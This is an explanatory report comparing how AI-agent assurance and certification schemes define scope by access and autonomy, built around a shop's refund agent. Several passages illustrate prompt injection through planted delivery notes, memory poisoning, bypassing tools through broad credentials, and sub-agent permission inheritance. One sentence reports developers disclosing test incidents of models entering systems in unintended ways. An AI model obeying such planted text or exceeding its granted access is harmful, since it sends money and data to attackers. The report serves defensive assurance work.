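# How assurance standards decide which AI agents to assess, by access and autonomy

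## What scope means when an AI agent is assessed

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal someone has set, choosing and carrying out actions with some autonomy. Agents answer customers, change records, write code and move money. Businesses that buy agents have begun to ask for outside evidence that the agents are secure and reliable, and several certification and assurance schemes now offer it.

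Each of these schemes has to define its scope, meaning which systems the assessor examines, what each system's boundary includes, and which requirements apply. This is difficult for agents because much of what an agent can do depends on the data, tools and permissions around the model, and the company running the agent can change those without changing the model.

### One run of an agent

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent's software gives the model the customer's message and a goal, which is to resolve the request under the shop's refund policy. The model responds with a tool call, a request to run a function outside the model, here a search of the order database. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model compares the order with the policy and makes a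 second tool call to refund $40 to the customer's card. When the payment system confirms the transfer, the model checks the result against its goal and makes a last call to email the customer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the same loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where an agent processes the model's output to perform part of a task and then feeds the result back to the model as further context. The model only fills in a template, and ordinary code deals with the payment system. The shop can therefore build a refund limit into that code, and the limit will hold regardless of what the model writes.

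The loop is also vulnerable because anything the model reads can affect what it does next. If someone plants a line in the courier's delivery notes telling the agent to send the refund to a different account, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, which NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection* describes as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Here, the shop's instructions and the courier's notes reach the model as one stretch of text. NIST calls the attack indirect when the hostile text is in outside material like these notes, and direct when the user types it. A successful attack does more harm through the refund agent, which sends money to a thief, than through a chatbot, which only gives a bad answer.

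### The terms, and how the definitions differ

The fullest set of definitions written with assurance in mind is a proposed glossary in *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC is the firm behind AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, and it discloses in the response that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It submitted the response in July 2026, after the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, asked in June for comments on draft practices for the use of AI in finance.

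AIUC defines an agent as AI-enabled software that pursues an externally specified goal and can, "with a degree of autonomy", select, sequence and execute actions. NIST's glossary similarly defines an agent as a program that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions toward a goal set from outside. Neither definition sets a minimum degree of autonomy, so a program in which the model only picks between two buttons might or might not count.

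The bigger differences concern the agentic system, AIUC's term for the whole arrangement in which one or more agents work. For the refund agent, this would include the model, its instructions, the order database, the payment tool, the agent's login credentials, any stored memory, and the manager who approves large refunds. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a narrower system, made up of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. It treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for this system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, uses almost the same wording but replaces "AI" with "SI" (super intelligence). Both NIST descriptions list only software, so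 an assessor who followed them strictly could leave the approving manager out of the assessment, whereas AIUC's definition includes human oversight.

NIST treats "AI agent" and "agentic AI" as synonyms, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, holds in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* that they are "not interchangeable". An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, while agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with little supervision. AIUC cites this kind of usage in support of its own distinction, but the two distinctions match only loosely. AIUC counts the refund agent, with its database and payment tool, as an agentic system, while the OECD would probably count it as just an agent.

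The terminology is still changing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares definitions from the OECD, NIST, Singapore, New Zealand, New South Wales and the UK's data protection regulator, among others. NIST also has a looser description, in *What is agentic AI?*, that adds learning from interactions, which an agent with a fixed model and no memory does not obviously do. NIST (2026) announced that a new draft of the attack taxonomy, now centred on agentic systems, is open for comment until December 18.

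AIUC's glossary defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can select and perform actions without a person approving them at the time, "considering the range, duration, reversibility, and potential consequences of those actions". Suppose two refund agents both act without approval, but one can refund at most $50 and the other has no limit. AIUC's wording gives grounds for rating the second agent as more autonomous, although a plain reading of autonomy would rate them equally.

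The glossary doesn't define access, though AIUC-1 relies on the idea. One of its requirements limits the data an agent can reach according to the agent's task and role and the user's role. Another restricts tool calls that would carry out unauthorised actions or open restricted information. Access, then, is the data a system can read and the tools and accounts it can use. A NIST taxonomy separates tools like calculators and scratchpads from those that let a model directly affect its surroundings, such as digital wallets, code execution, phone calls and robotic arms.

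Access and autonomy can vary independently. A refund agent has broad access but little autonomy if a manager approves every payment. An agent that tidies a folder of test files overnight has little access but a lot of autonomy.

The operating envelope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, actions, limits and approval rules within which the operator has authorised a system to run. For the shop, it might allow refunds of up to $100 on orders from the past year, require a manager's approval for larger refunds, and require a person to handle any complaint that mentions an injury. The system boundary lists the components, data, tools and permissions that an assessment covers. It includes the shop's payment tool, but the $100 limit on using that tool is part of the envelope.

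### Assurance, certification and evaluation

People in the field use "audit" for several of these activities. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted two or three meanings in one day of presentations, from checks built into computer chips to reviews of corporate practice. Three narrower terms are therefore more useful.

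A model evaluation tests how a model behaves on a chosen set of inputs. An evaluator might plant hostile instructions in 500 documents and count how many the model follows. The count is informative, but it depends on which documents the evaluator chose and what the model was able to do at the time. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if they are reported selectively or obscurely. Evaluations of agents have a further limit. According to AIUC, assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under appropriate control; the 500-document test, for example, does not check the shop's refund ceiling.

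Assurance goes further. Someone independent of the system's developers and operators uses evidence to assess whether the controls suit their purpose and work. A control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can check, and AIUC gives an example with a refund agent much like the shop's. The assessor would look at the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and decide matters outside its remit. The report would record the findings, the repairs and retests, the remaining risk and any conditions on approval.

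Sources differ on the independence part of this definition. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also counts work by developers and deployers as assurance, but gives third parties a particularly important role in verification. AIUC would accept an internal team if it is separate from development and operation.

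Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets specified criteria. It can rest on the same evidence as assurance, but an assurance reviewer also has to ask whether the controls are adequate for the particular use. If the criteria don't cover refund ceilings, an agent without one can meet them all and be correctly certified. An assurance review of the shop's own deployment ought to catch the gap. AIUC asks the FSB to distinguish between the two terms, and adds that neither should imply a guarantee of safety.

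### Who takes part

The developer builds the agent, often on another company's model. The deployer uses it in a business, with real data and accounts. The buyer pays for the agent, relies on whatever evidence the seller can provide, and often becomes the deployer when the contract starts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) make the customer responsible for designing and enforcing controls within its own organisation, so buying an agent does not transfer that responsibility to someone else. AIUC likewise leaves it to the financial institution, rather than the assessor or the tool provider, to decide whether a deployment fits its risk appetite.

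The assessor gathers and tests the evidence, and the certificate issuer decides whether it meets the criteria. An accreditation body vouches for the competence of both. Companies seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, go to certification bodies that hold such accreditation.

AIUC-1 combines several of these roles. External auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also accredits the auditors. It sells the insurance that certification makes available, too. AIUC's founders reply that the company would bear the losses on certified agents, which gives it a reason to be strict.

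### Three questions, and how a true certificate can miss

Auditors usually begin an assessment by establishing which agentic systems it will cover, as Schellman, an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, does. A company with many agents typically starts with the riskiest. Its other agents may have the same brand name without having been assessed.

The next part of scope is the boundary, which AIUC says may include model versions, prompts, memory, credentials, connected systems, sub-agents, spending limits, human approval points and outside suppliers. Leaving out any one of them can change the result. If the assessor examines the refund agent but not the courier's notes it reads, the assessment won't cover the instruction planted in those notes.

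Scoping also involves deciding which requirements apply. For an agent that issues refunds, AIUC-1's requirement that outside experts test tool calls at least every three months is directly relevant, while its requirement on preventing security flaws in agent-generated code has little relevance. Some requirements are optional, including the one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

Suppose a software company sells the refund agent to many shops and holds a certificate for its standard version. One shop buys the agent and adapts it.

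| | Version the assessor examined | Version the shop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming requests | Web chat | Web chat and email with attachments |
| Data | Order records | Order records and full customer profiles |
| Refund ceiling | $100 | $1,000 |
| Human approval | Every refund over $50 | None |

The certificate is accurate and the developer has hidden nothing. The assessor tested the agent, and its controls worked. But the shop runs a system that no one has assessed. This system has an extra route for hostile text, puts more personal data at risk, and could lose up to ten times as much money through a single mistake. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate will not cover what the buyer uses.

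Existing schemes and proposals set scope in four main ways. The first is to certify the organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the assessor examines the management system, meaning the policies, roles and review processes a company uses to govern its AI. The second is to certify a named deployment, meaning a particular agent with its tools and permissions, as AIUC-1 does. The third is to grade systems by autonomy and set stricter requirements for higher grades. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) sets out levels of autonomy and argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control. The fourth is to select systems by what they are for and how much harm their failure would do. The FSB's draft takes this approach when it scales independent review to the importance and risk of each use.

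## Certifying the organisation that builds or runs AI

An assessor who certifies an organisation asks who approves a new AI system, how staff judge its risks, and what they do when something goes wrong. The assessor looks at individual agents mainly to check whether these processes work.

Certifying the organisation makes most sense for a company with many agents. Suppose the company that sells the refund agent runs forty agents, and its engineers change a prompt, a tool or a model version most days. If an assessor tested them one at a time, several would have changed before the last report was ready. The process for approving changes is more stable than the agents. If it works, it also covers agents the company has not built yet, and small internal ones that nobody would pay to certify separately. Faults in governance also tend to affect several agents. If no one decides which agents may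 hold payment credentials, more than one will probably hold them when it shouldn't, and repairing the agent that failed a test does not fix the others.

Responsibility is also clearer at this level. BSI, a British certification body, argues that companies often spread AI oversight across departments with no single leader, and that ISO/IEC 42001 corrects this with defined roles, decision rights and reporting to the board. BSI sells certification to the standard, but its point about authority is sound. A tester can report that the refund agent has no ceiling on refunds, but only management can take the agent offline until it has one.

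The approach can also use existing institutions. Accreditation bodies have overseen management-system auditors for decades, and in 2025 ISO published requirements for those who audit AI management systems. Standards Australia's guide to ISO/IEC 42001, *Spotlight on*, notes that the standard has the same structure as ISO's other management standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can therefore add AI to a management system its staff and auditors already know.

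### How ISO/IEC 42001 sets scope

ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. *ISO Fact Sheet 2 Applicability*, from the New Zealand government agency Callaghan Innovation, describes the standard as covering a wide range of systems in every sector, though small or low-risk systems may be exempt if the organisation can justify it. An agent needs no minimum level of access or autonomy to be covered.

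The organisation draws the boundary itself. Clause 4.3 requires it to determine the boundaries and applicability of its AI management system, taking into account its own circumstances and what customers, regulators and others require of it, and to keep the result as a document. (Clause 1 also has the heading "Scope", but it describes what the standard covers. The requirements on the organisation are in clauses 4 to 10, as a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance explains.)

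*Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by the audit firm Sensiba, recommends that a company start by identifying its roles. It may be a provider, producer or user of AI, or several of these, and the requirements differ by role. The company then decides which AI systems to include in the audit, which can cover its own products, tools it buys and systems still in development. The refund agent's seller could write a scope that covers all forty agents, or one limited to "development and support of the refund agent". Either scope can lead to a valid certificate, but only the wider one delivers the promised benefit of covering many systems with one assessment.

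The audit normally has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor looks for evidence that people do what the documents describe. Standards Australia lists the records a company should expect to keep, including an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, competence records and event logs.

At the refund company, the auditor might pick the refund agent from the inventory, ask for its risk assessment, interview the manager who approved it, and compare last month's changes with the approval records. If an engineer raised the refund ceiling from $100 to $1,000 without the review that company policy requires, the auditor reports a nonconformity, and the company has to correct it and address the cause. Auditors work from samples, so they may never examine many of the other 39 agents. The standard also doesn't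 require the auditor to put a hostile line in the courier's notes and watch what the agent does. Unless the company's own plans called for such a test, the auditor wouldn't ask whether the company had run one.

### The statement of applicability

The company's risk assessment largely determines which requirements apply. Staff identify the risks of each AI system, estimate how likely and how serious they are, and compare the results with criteria the company has set. They choose controls for the risks that need treatment, then check Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls, for any necessary ones they missed. They can also add their own. The statement of applicability records each control the company includes or leaves out, and why. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

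A few lines from a statement for the refund company might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of event logs (Annex A) | Included | Staff must be able to trace every refund |
| Suppliers (Annex A) | Included | Another company provides the model |
| Data preparation (Annex A) | Excluded | The company trains no models |
| Refund ceiling of $100, fixed in code | Added by the company | The risk assessment rated mistaken payments as high |

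The auditor checks whether the reasons fit the risk assessment and whether the controls operate. For a buyer, the statement is often more informative than the certificate, although the company does not have to publish it.

The last line of the table shows how the standard deals with access and autonomy. No control in Annex A requires a spending limit for an agent with a payment tool, or more testing for an agent that acts without approval. Annex C, which is guidance, names the level of automation as a possible source of risk, but the company decides how much weight to give it. NIST has published a crosswalk between its risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches the draft's clauses on risk assessment and treatment with a NIST practice in which an organisation bases its level of risk management on its own risk tolerance.

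Two companies with identical refund agents can therefore have different controls and both earn the certificate. One treats $1,000 refunds without approval as a serious risk and adds a refund limit. The other has wider margins, accepts the risk and has management sign off on it. The auditor cannot decide how much money a company should be willing to lose, but can challenge inconsistent ratings, because the standard requires a method that gives consistent and comparable results. The second company would struggle to justify its decision if it had rated a similar billing agent as high risk.

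That is reasonable when the company bears the loss, since it knows its own business and a fixed rule about tools might soon be out of date. It is harder to defend when customers bear the loss, for instance when an agent leaks their profiles. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this by requiring a separate impact assessment of the consequences for individuals, groups and society, but the company carries out that assessment too.

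### SOC 2 and STAR for AI

Many business buyers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company's management describes the system. The report must cover security, and management chooses whether to add any of four other categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

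For the refund company, a SOC 2 auditor would test who can change the agent's code, how the company grants and withdraws credentials, and how it handles security incidents. The credential tests cover some of the agent's access, because its login to the payment system is a credential. The main gap is that SOC 2 has no criteria specifically for the model's behaviour, such as whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a delivery note, invents a refund policy or strays from its task. The closest category is processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is accurate and authorised, but a company can leave it out of the audit.

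Audit firms have begun to sell additions that fill the gap. Coalfire presents the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme as a way to extend SOC 2 beyond traditional IT and cloud controls. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the audit firm Schellman, reports that the AICPA has joined with AIUC to offer SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1 certification.

STAR for AI covers AI services, a narrower unit than the whole organisation. Its basis is the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance controls, and companies fill in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, on how their service implements each one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* and its overview page, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, set out the current levels:

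| Level | What the company needs | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Completed AI-CAIQ | No outside check |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted badge | Completed AI-CAIQ | Automated scoring |
| Level 2 | AI-CAIQ that has passed automated scoring, plus an audit under ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 | Automated scoring and an independent auditor |

Level 2 has become stricter and wider since its launch in November 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders. At launch, a company needed ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a completed questionnaire and an automated score (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, 2025). It could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. An accredited body had audited the management system, but the launch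 conditions did not require an auditor to check the answers about specific AI controls.

In March 2026 the Alliance issued *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which covers certification bodies that assess companies against the controls matrix as part of an ISO audit. Since October, the Alliance's submission guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), has required the auditor to file the certification. With these changes, an independent assessor reviews more of the AI-specific material.

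A company can now reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, without certifying an AI management system. The Cloud Security Alliance says that ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that "the management system exists" and that the matrix supplies the additional AI and cloud security controls. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have gone through quite different audits, so a buyer should ask which route each took. The public registry can also display certificates from AIUC-1, a separate scheme, and a draft extension of STAR would deal specifically with agents.

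### The White House commitments

Outside these schemes, the largest US developers have promised audits of their own controls. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls operate and that staff fix any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

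The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors could be in place a month before the standards, and would then begin without settled criteria to audit against.

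The scope of the audits is only partly clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean much more or much less than that. The statement also refers to monitoring alignment around "critical areas", a phrase that Faisal (2026) notes is still undefined in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind them.

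Desai objects that the accord does not specify who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can perform them, but the criticism still seems right, and it applies equally to the scope of the assessments.

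The accord addresses access by calling for controls that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind during testing. But the auditor examines the developer's controls on its frontier models. A shop that connects one of those models to its payment system has not signed the accord, and the audit does not cover the shop's refund limit.

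### The agent nobody tested

The main objection to certifying organisations is that a certified company can run an agent nobody has tested. The company may have left the agent out of scope, or the auditor may not have sampled it. Even an agent in the sample may be untested, though all its records are in order. Suppose the refund company's staff assessed the agent, wrongly assumed that the courier's notes were trustworthy, rated prompt injection as a low risk and obtained the right signatures. The auditor could find that they had followed the process and still miss the mistake.

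Supporters can reply that assessing the organisation and assessing its agents complement each other. A test of the refund agent applies only to the configuration the tester saw. Someone in the company then has to notice the next change, decide whether it calls for a new test, and have the authority to stop the release. A management-system audit checks whether the company has such a person. Test results also help the auditor. If outside testers break into three agents that the company rated as low risk, something is wrong with how the company rates risk, and the fix should apply to all forty agents.

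The two kinds of work also need different skills. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to evaluate governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

This reply works for a company that does both, but the organisational certificate alone is still weak evidence about a particular agent. A shop whose supplier holds only ISO/IEC 42001 certification has some reason to expect the supplier to handle a reported fault properly, but little reason to think the agent will resist a planted instruction. That may be enough for an agent that tidies test files, where a separate test could cost more than any likely mistake, but not for one with access to the shop's payment system.

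## Certifying one named agent deployment

A shop that wants to know whether its refund agent will resist a planted instruction needs that agent tested with the shop's own payment tool, login and limits. Under AIUC-1, a company names the agents it wants to certify, an assessor examines them as the company has configured them, and the certificate applies to those agents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) presents AIUC-1 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001.

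### Why a tested model or a certified supplier is not enough

Suppose a developer finds that its model resists 98% of planted instructions, and two shops build refund agents on it. Attackers plant instructions in 1,000 delivery notes at each shop, and at the developer's rate 20 succeed. The first shop caps each refund at $100, so it loses at most $2,000. The second caps each refund at $1,000 and could lose $20,000. The developer's figure is the same for both shops, so it cannot be used to tell which has the better controls. The actual rate at either shop may also be different, because its prompts and documents differ from those in the developer's test.

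A supplier's certificate has the same weakness because it stays the same regardless of which shop buys the agent or how the shop sets it up. AIUC therefore told the FSB that certifications of providers and evaluations of models can inform a buyer's checks but "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use has the right configuration and controls. It asked the FSB to add this point to its draft practice on outside suppliers. According to AIUC, the FSB had already observed that existing assurance tools may not show how a firm can safely integrate an agent into its own environment.

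When a bank rates a deployment as important or risky, AIUC wants the assessment to end in a written conclusion. The document would state the findings, the remaining risk, who is accountable and which changes would call for a new assessment. A reader could then trace one risk, such as a refund to the wrong account, through the control meant to prevent it, the test of that control and the decision to go live.

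AIUC earns money from assessing deployments, so its support for these assessments is unsurprising. The warning from Staufer and colleagues about selective or obscure reporting is a good reason to record the configuration a tester examined, but it doesn't show that every important deployment needs its own assessment.

AIUC-1 also relies on evidence about the model for some risks. Its requirements on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse each have one main control, the model developer's own test results. A shop could hardly test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the answer would vary little between shops. On copyright, the standard allows the model provider's protections, such as a promise to cover legal claims, to be the main safeguard.

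AIUC therefore recommends two layers of work to the FSB. Authorities and industry would develop consistent provider disclosures, notice of changes, and pooled assurance, in which several institutions share one review of a common supplier. Each institution would then assess its own configuration and record what it could not find out and how it has compensated. This division seems right to me for economy as well as safety, because forty banks that use the same model do not each need to test it, but each has its own set of permissions to assess.

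### The origin of AIUC-1

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. One investor was Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, who had seen customers' worries about trust first-hand when it launched its coding assistant, Copilot. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared its standard to SOC 2, which had helped start-ups show large customers that they were trustworthy.

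The plan paired the standard with insurance. Kvist argued that society could not leave safety to the AI developers, because they were already retreating from voluntary commitments, and that insurance would align incentives and keep up with the technology. Kvist also predicted a $500 billion market for agent liability insurance by 2030, larger than the market for cyber insurance. Insurers have their own reason to look at individual deployments, because two agents from the same company are different risks, and should have different premiums, if only one has a refund ceiling.

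Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that every AIUC-1 requirement maps to existing standards and that the new material covers what those standards leave out about agents. Its author had argued for governing agents by adding a layer to what companies already have, and welcomed AIUC-1 as an example. A company with a SOC 2 report should therefore find some of the requirements familiar, such as access reviews and incident plans.

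### From a list of products to a scope

Scoping begins with choosing which agents to assess. Schellman advises a company with several agents to start with those that make the most decisions on their own, have access to the most sensitive data, or would do the most harm if they failed. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives three examples of high-risk uses that suit the standard: customer-facing agents that could damage the brand, agents with access to confidential data, and agents that handle critical workflows.

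The refund agent meets nearly all the criteria. It is harder to choose between an agent that reads medical records but only drafts replies for staff, and one that reads nothing confidential but posts publicly under the company's name. Both are near the front of the auditors' lists, which do not rank one above the other. The lists are also only advice, so a company can start with a different agent. Schellman mentions pressure from customers and procurement teams as a common reason to seek certification, and those customers will ask about the agent they are buying. An internal agent that pays the company's own suppliers may wait longer for certification even if it is riskier, because no customer asks about it.

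Next, the company describes the agent. According to AIUC's submission, scoping depends on capabilities, architecture and deployment context. The refund agent's capabilities include reading orders, sending money and writing emails. Its architecture is how its parts fit together, such as whether the refund ceiling is in code or only in the model's instructions, and whether the agent remembers earlier conversations. The deployment context is who uses the agent and for what. If a hospital's billing department ran the same agent with the same tools, a mistaken email would disclose that someone had been a patient.

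Such a description is more useful with numbers. For banks, AIUC suggests monitoring the types of financial actions an agent can take, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, the volume and sensitivity of the records it can reach, and the time staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. AIUC proposed these as measures of exposure, not as scoping criteria for AIUC-1, but they would work well here. If the refund agent can send 300 refunds a day of up to $100 each, a fault could cost $30,000 a day. If the shop takes three days to notice, the exposure is $90,000.

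The company and the assessor then draw the boundary and work out which requirements apply. AIUC keeps the rules on applicability in its online registry and does not reproduce them in its submission to the FSB. An unsigned wiki entry, *AIUC-1*, reports that the January 2026 release introduced a scoping questionnaire based on an agent's capabilities. The result is a scoping document. In a listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace, a consultant who offers to draft one says it links the evidence on the system's documentation, the agent's configuration and capabilities, and its guardrails. It also records any optional controls the company has chosen to include.

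The rest of the assessment starts only then. According to Schellman, AIUC's team first looks for gaps and helps the company close them. After that, AIUC runs technical tests on the system in production, and the company has an outside audit. The whole process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks. One audit can include several agents, but a company with forty will probably have to leave some out.

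### The boundary, part by part

AIUC's submission lists what the boundary of an agentic system may include. The table applies this list to the refund agent and gives an example of what an assessor could miss by leaving out each part.

| Part of the system | What the assessor could miss |
|---|---|
| Models and their versions | A new version obeys planted instructions that the old one ignored |
| Prompts, policies and guardrails | The shop's prompt tells the agent never to turn down a complaint |
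| Retrieval sources, context and memory | The courier's notes contain hostile text |
| Tools, code execution, outside messages and connected systems | A second payment tool has no refund ceiling |
| Identities, credentials and permissions | The agent's login can also change customers' bank details |
| Sub-agents and the software that coordinates them | A helper agent can send refunds that the main agent cannot |
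| Human approval and escalation points | The manager approves refunds without reading them |
| Limits on money, time, rate and volume | Each refund has a ceiling, but the number of refunds does not |
| Monitoring, incident response and recovery | The stop button leaves queued payments running |
| Production environment and third parties | The live system has connections that the test system lacked |

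Assessors need to check tools and permissions separately because the danger of a tool depends partly on the login behind it. The shop's payment tool may offer the model a single function, "refund this order". But if the login also allows payments to new bank accounts, and the agent can run code, a hostile instruction might lead the agent to bypass the tool and use the login directly. An assessor who looked only at the list of tools would report that the agent can only issue refunds.

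Testers can easily overlook an agent's memory. Suppose a customer falsely tells the agent that the shop has raised its refund limit for loyal customers, and the agent saves this as a fact. The next customer says nothing hostile and still gets too large a refund. A tester who starts every test with an empty memory will miss this failure.

Human approval can be a weaker safeguard than it appears on paper. An assessor who treats the manager as outside the system can check only that the approval screen appears, not whether the manager has time to review each request. If the agent sends 200 requests an hour, the manager has 18 seconds for each. Limits can also fail when the assessor considers them one at a time. If each refund is capped at $100 but the number of refunds is not, a thief can take $5,000 in fifty refunds, which software can request in a few minutes.

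A main agent with broad permissions may start a sub-agent to look up a delivery date, and the sub-agent may receive the same permissions without anyone deciding that it should. AIUC-1 mentions this "silent inheritance" among the controls a company may adopt. Outside the company, the model provider can replace a model version and the courier can change the format of its notes. AIUC-1 requires the company to check its model providers and log third parties' connections to the system, but neither step lets the assessor control what those parties do.

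The operating envelope also includes limits and approval points. An assessor has to check both that the code enforces each limit and that the limit isn't set too high.

AIUC says the boundary "may include" these parts depending on the use, so the list is shorter for an agent without memory or helpers. The assessor should still confirm that those parts are absent, because companies do not always know which features their supplier has switched on.

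### How an agent's abilities change the requirements

The July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six areas. For each requirement, it lists controls that a company should have and others that it may have. Some requirements matter for almost any agent, and others only for agents with a particular ability.

If the shop puts its refund agent on the phone, the assessor has to check for a spoken or other audio notice that the agent is an AI, even though the model, the payment tool and the ceiling are unchanged. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that the January 2026 revision introduced controls specific to voice. In the July text, the disclosure requirement includes telling people at the start of a call that they are dealing with an AI, for example by an audio notice. A caller can't see the permanent label that a chat window can show.

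The July text also has a requirement, A008, on secrets such as passwords, access tokens and private keys. It has three main controls. First, the company should detect secrets that users enter, by looking for known patterns or for strings too random to be ordinary text, and then warn the user, refuse to store the secret or alert the deployer. Second, the company should keep secrets out of code the agent writes, for instance by scanning the code before the agent saves it. Third, it should securely store the credentials users supply for connected services.

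The company can implement the last control by encrypting stored credentials, restricting each one to a single tool and session, or fetching each one only at the moment of the tool call. The third option keeps the credential out of the context window, which is the text the model reads. Only the surrounding code handles the credential, so an instruction planted through prompt injection can't get the model to repeat it.

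The requirement on generated code, B010, also has three main controls. The first covers common weaknesses in web software. For example, when an agent writes code that searches a database, the code should keep a visitor's input separate from the database command so that the visitor cannot insert commands. The second covers logins and permissions, for which the agent should use established libraries and avoid inventing its own cryptography. The third covers packages, the ready-made software that programmers download from public registries. Models sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with hostile code. The company can have the agent confirm that a package exists before including it and avoid packages whose names closely imitate those of popular ones.

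The same standard leads to different work for these three agents. The table is based on the wording of the requirements, but AIUC's registry is the definitive source for which ones apply.

| What the assessor would look at | Refund agent on web chat | Refund agent on the phone | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tool calls | Refunds and order searches | Refunds and order searches | Commands, files and connected services |
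| Disclosure that it is an AI | Notice in the chat | Spoken notice | Notice in the interface |
| Secrets (A008) | Pasted secrets and the stored payment login | The stored payment login | Pasted secrets, secrets in code and stored logins |
| Generated code (B010) | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | All three controls |

An agent's abilities also change the content of requirements that apply to everyone. AIUC-1 requires the company to draw up a risk taxonomy, a list of possible harms graded by severity, based on what the system can do and where it runs. Two other requirements depend on this list. One requires safeguards against the agent's high-risk outputs, and the other requires outside tests for the same risks. If the refund company leaves "tells a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe to use" off its list, neither requirement obliges it to guard against that answer or have someone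 test for it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but it matters less in AIUC-1, because that standard also names risks the company did not choose. AIUC-1 has separate outside tests for prompt injection, harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. It also lists transaction caps among the controls for agents that use tools on their own, but it leaves the amount to the company, so a cap of $100 and a cap of $10,000 could both satisfy it.

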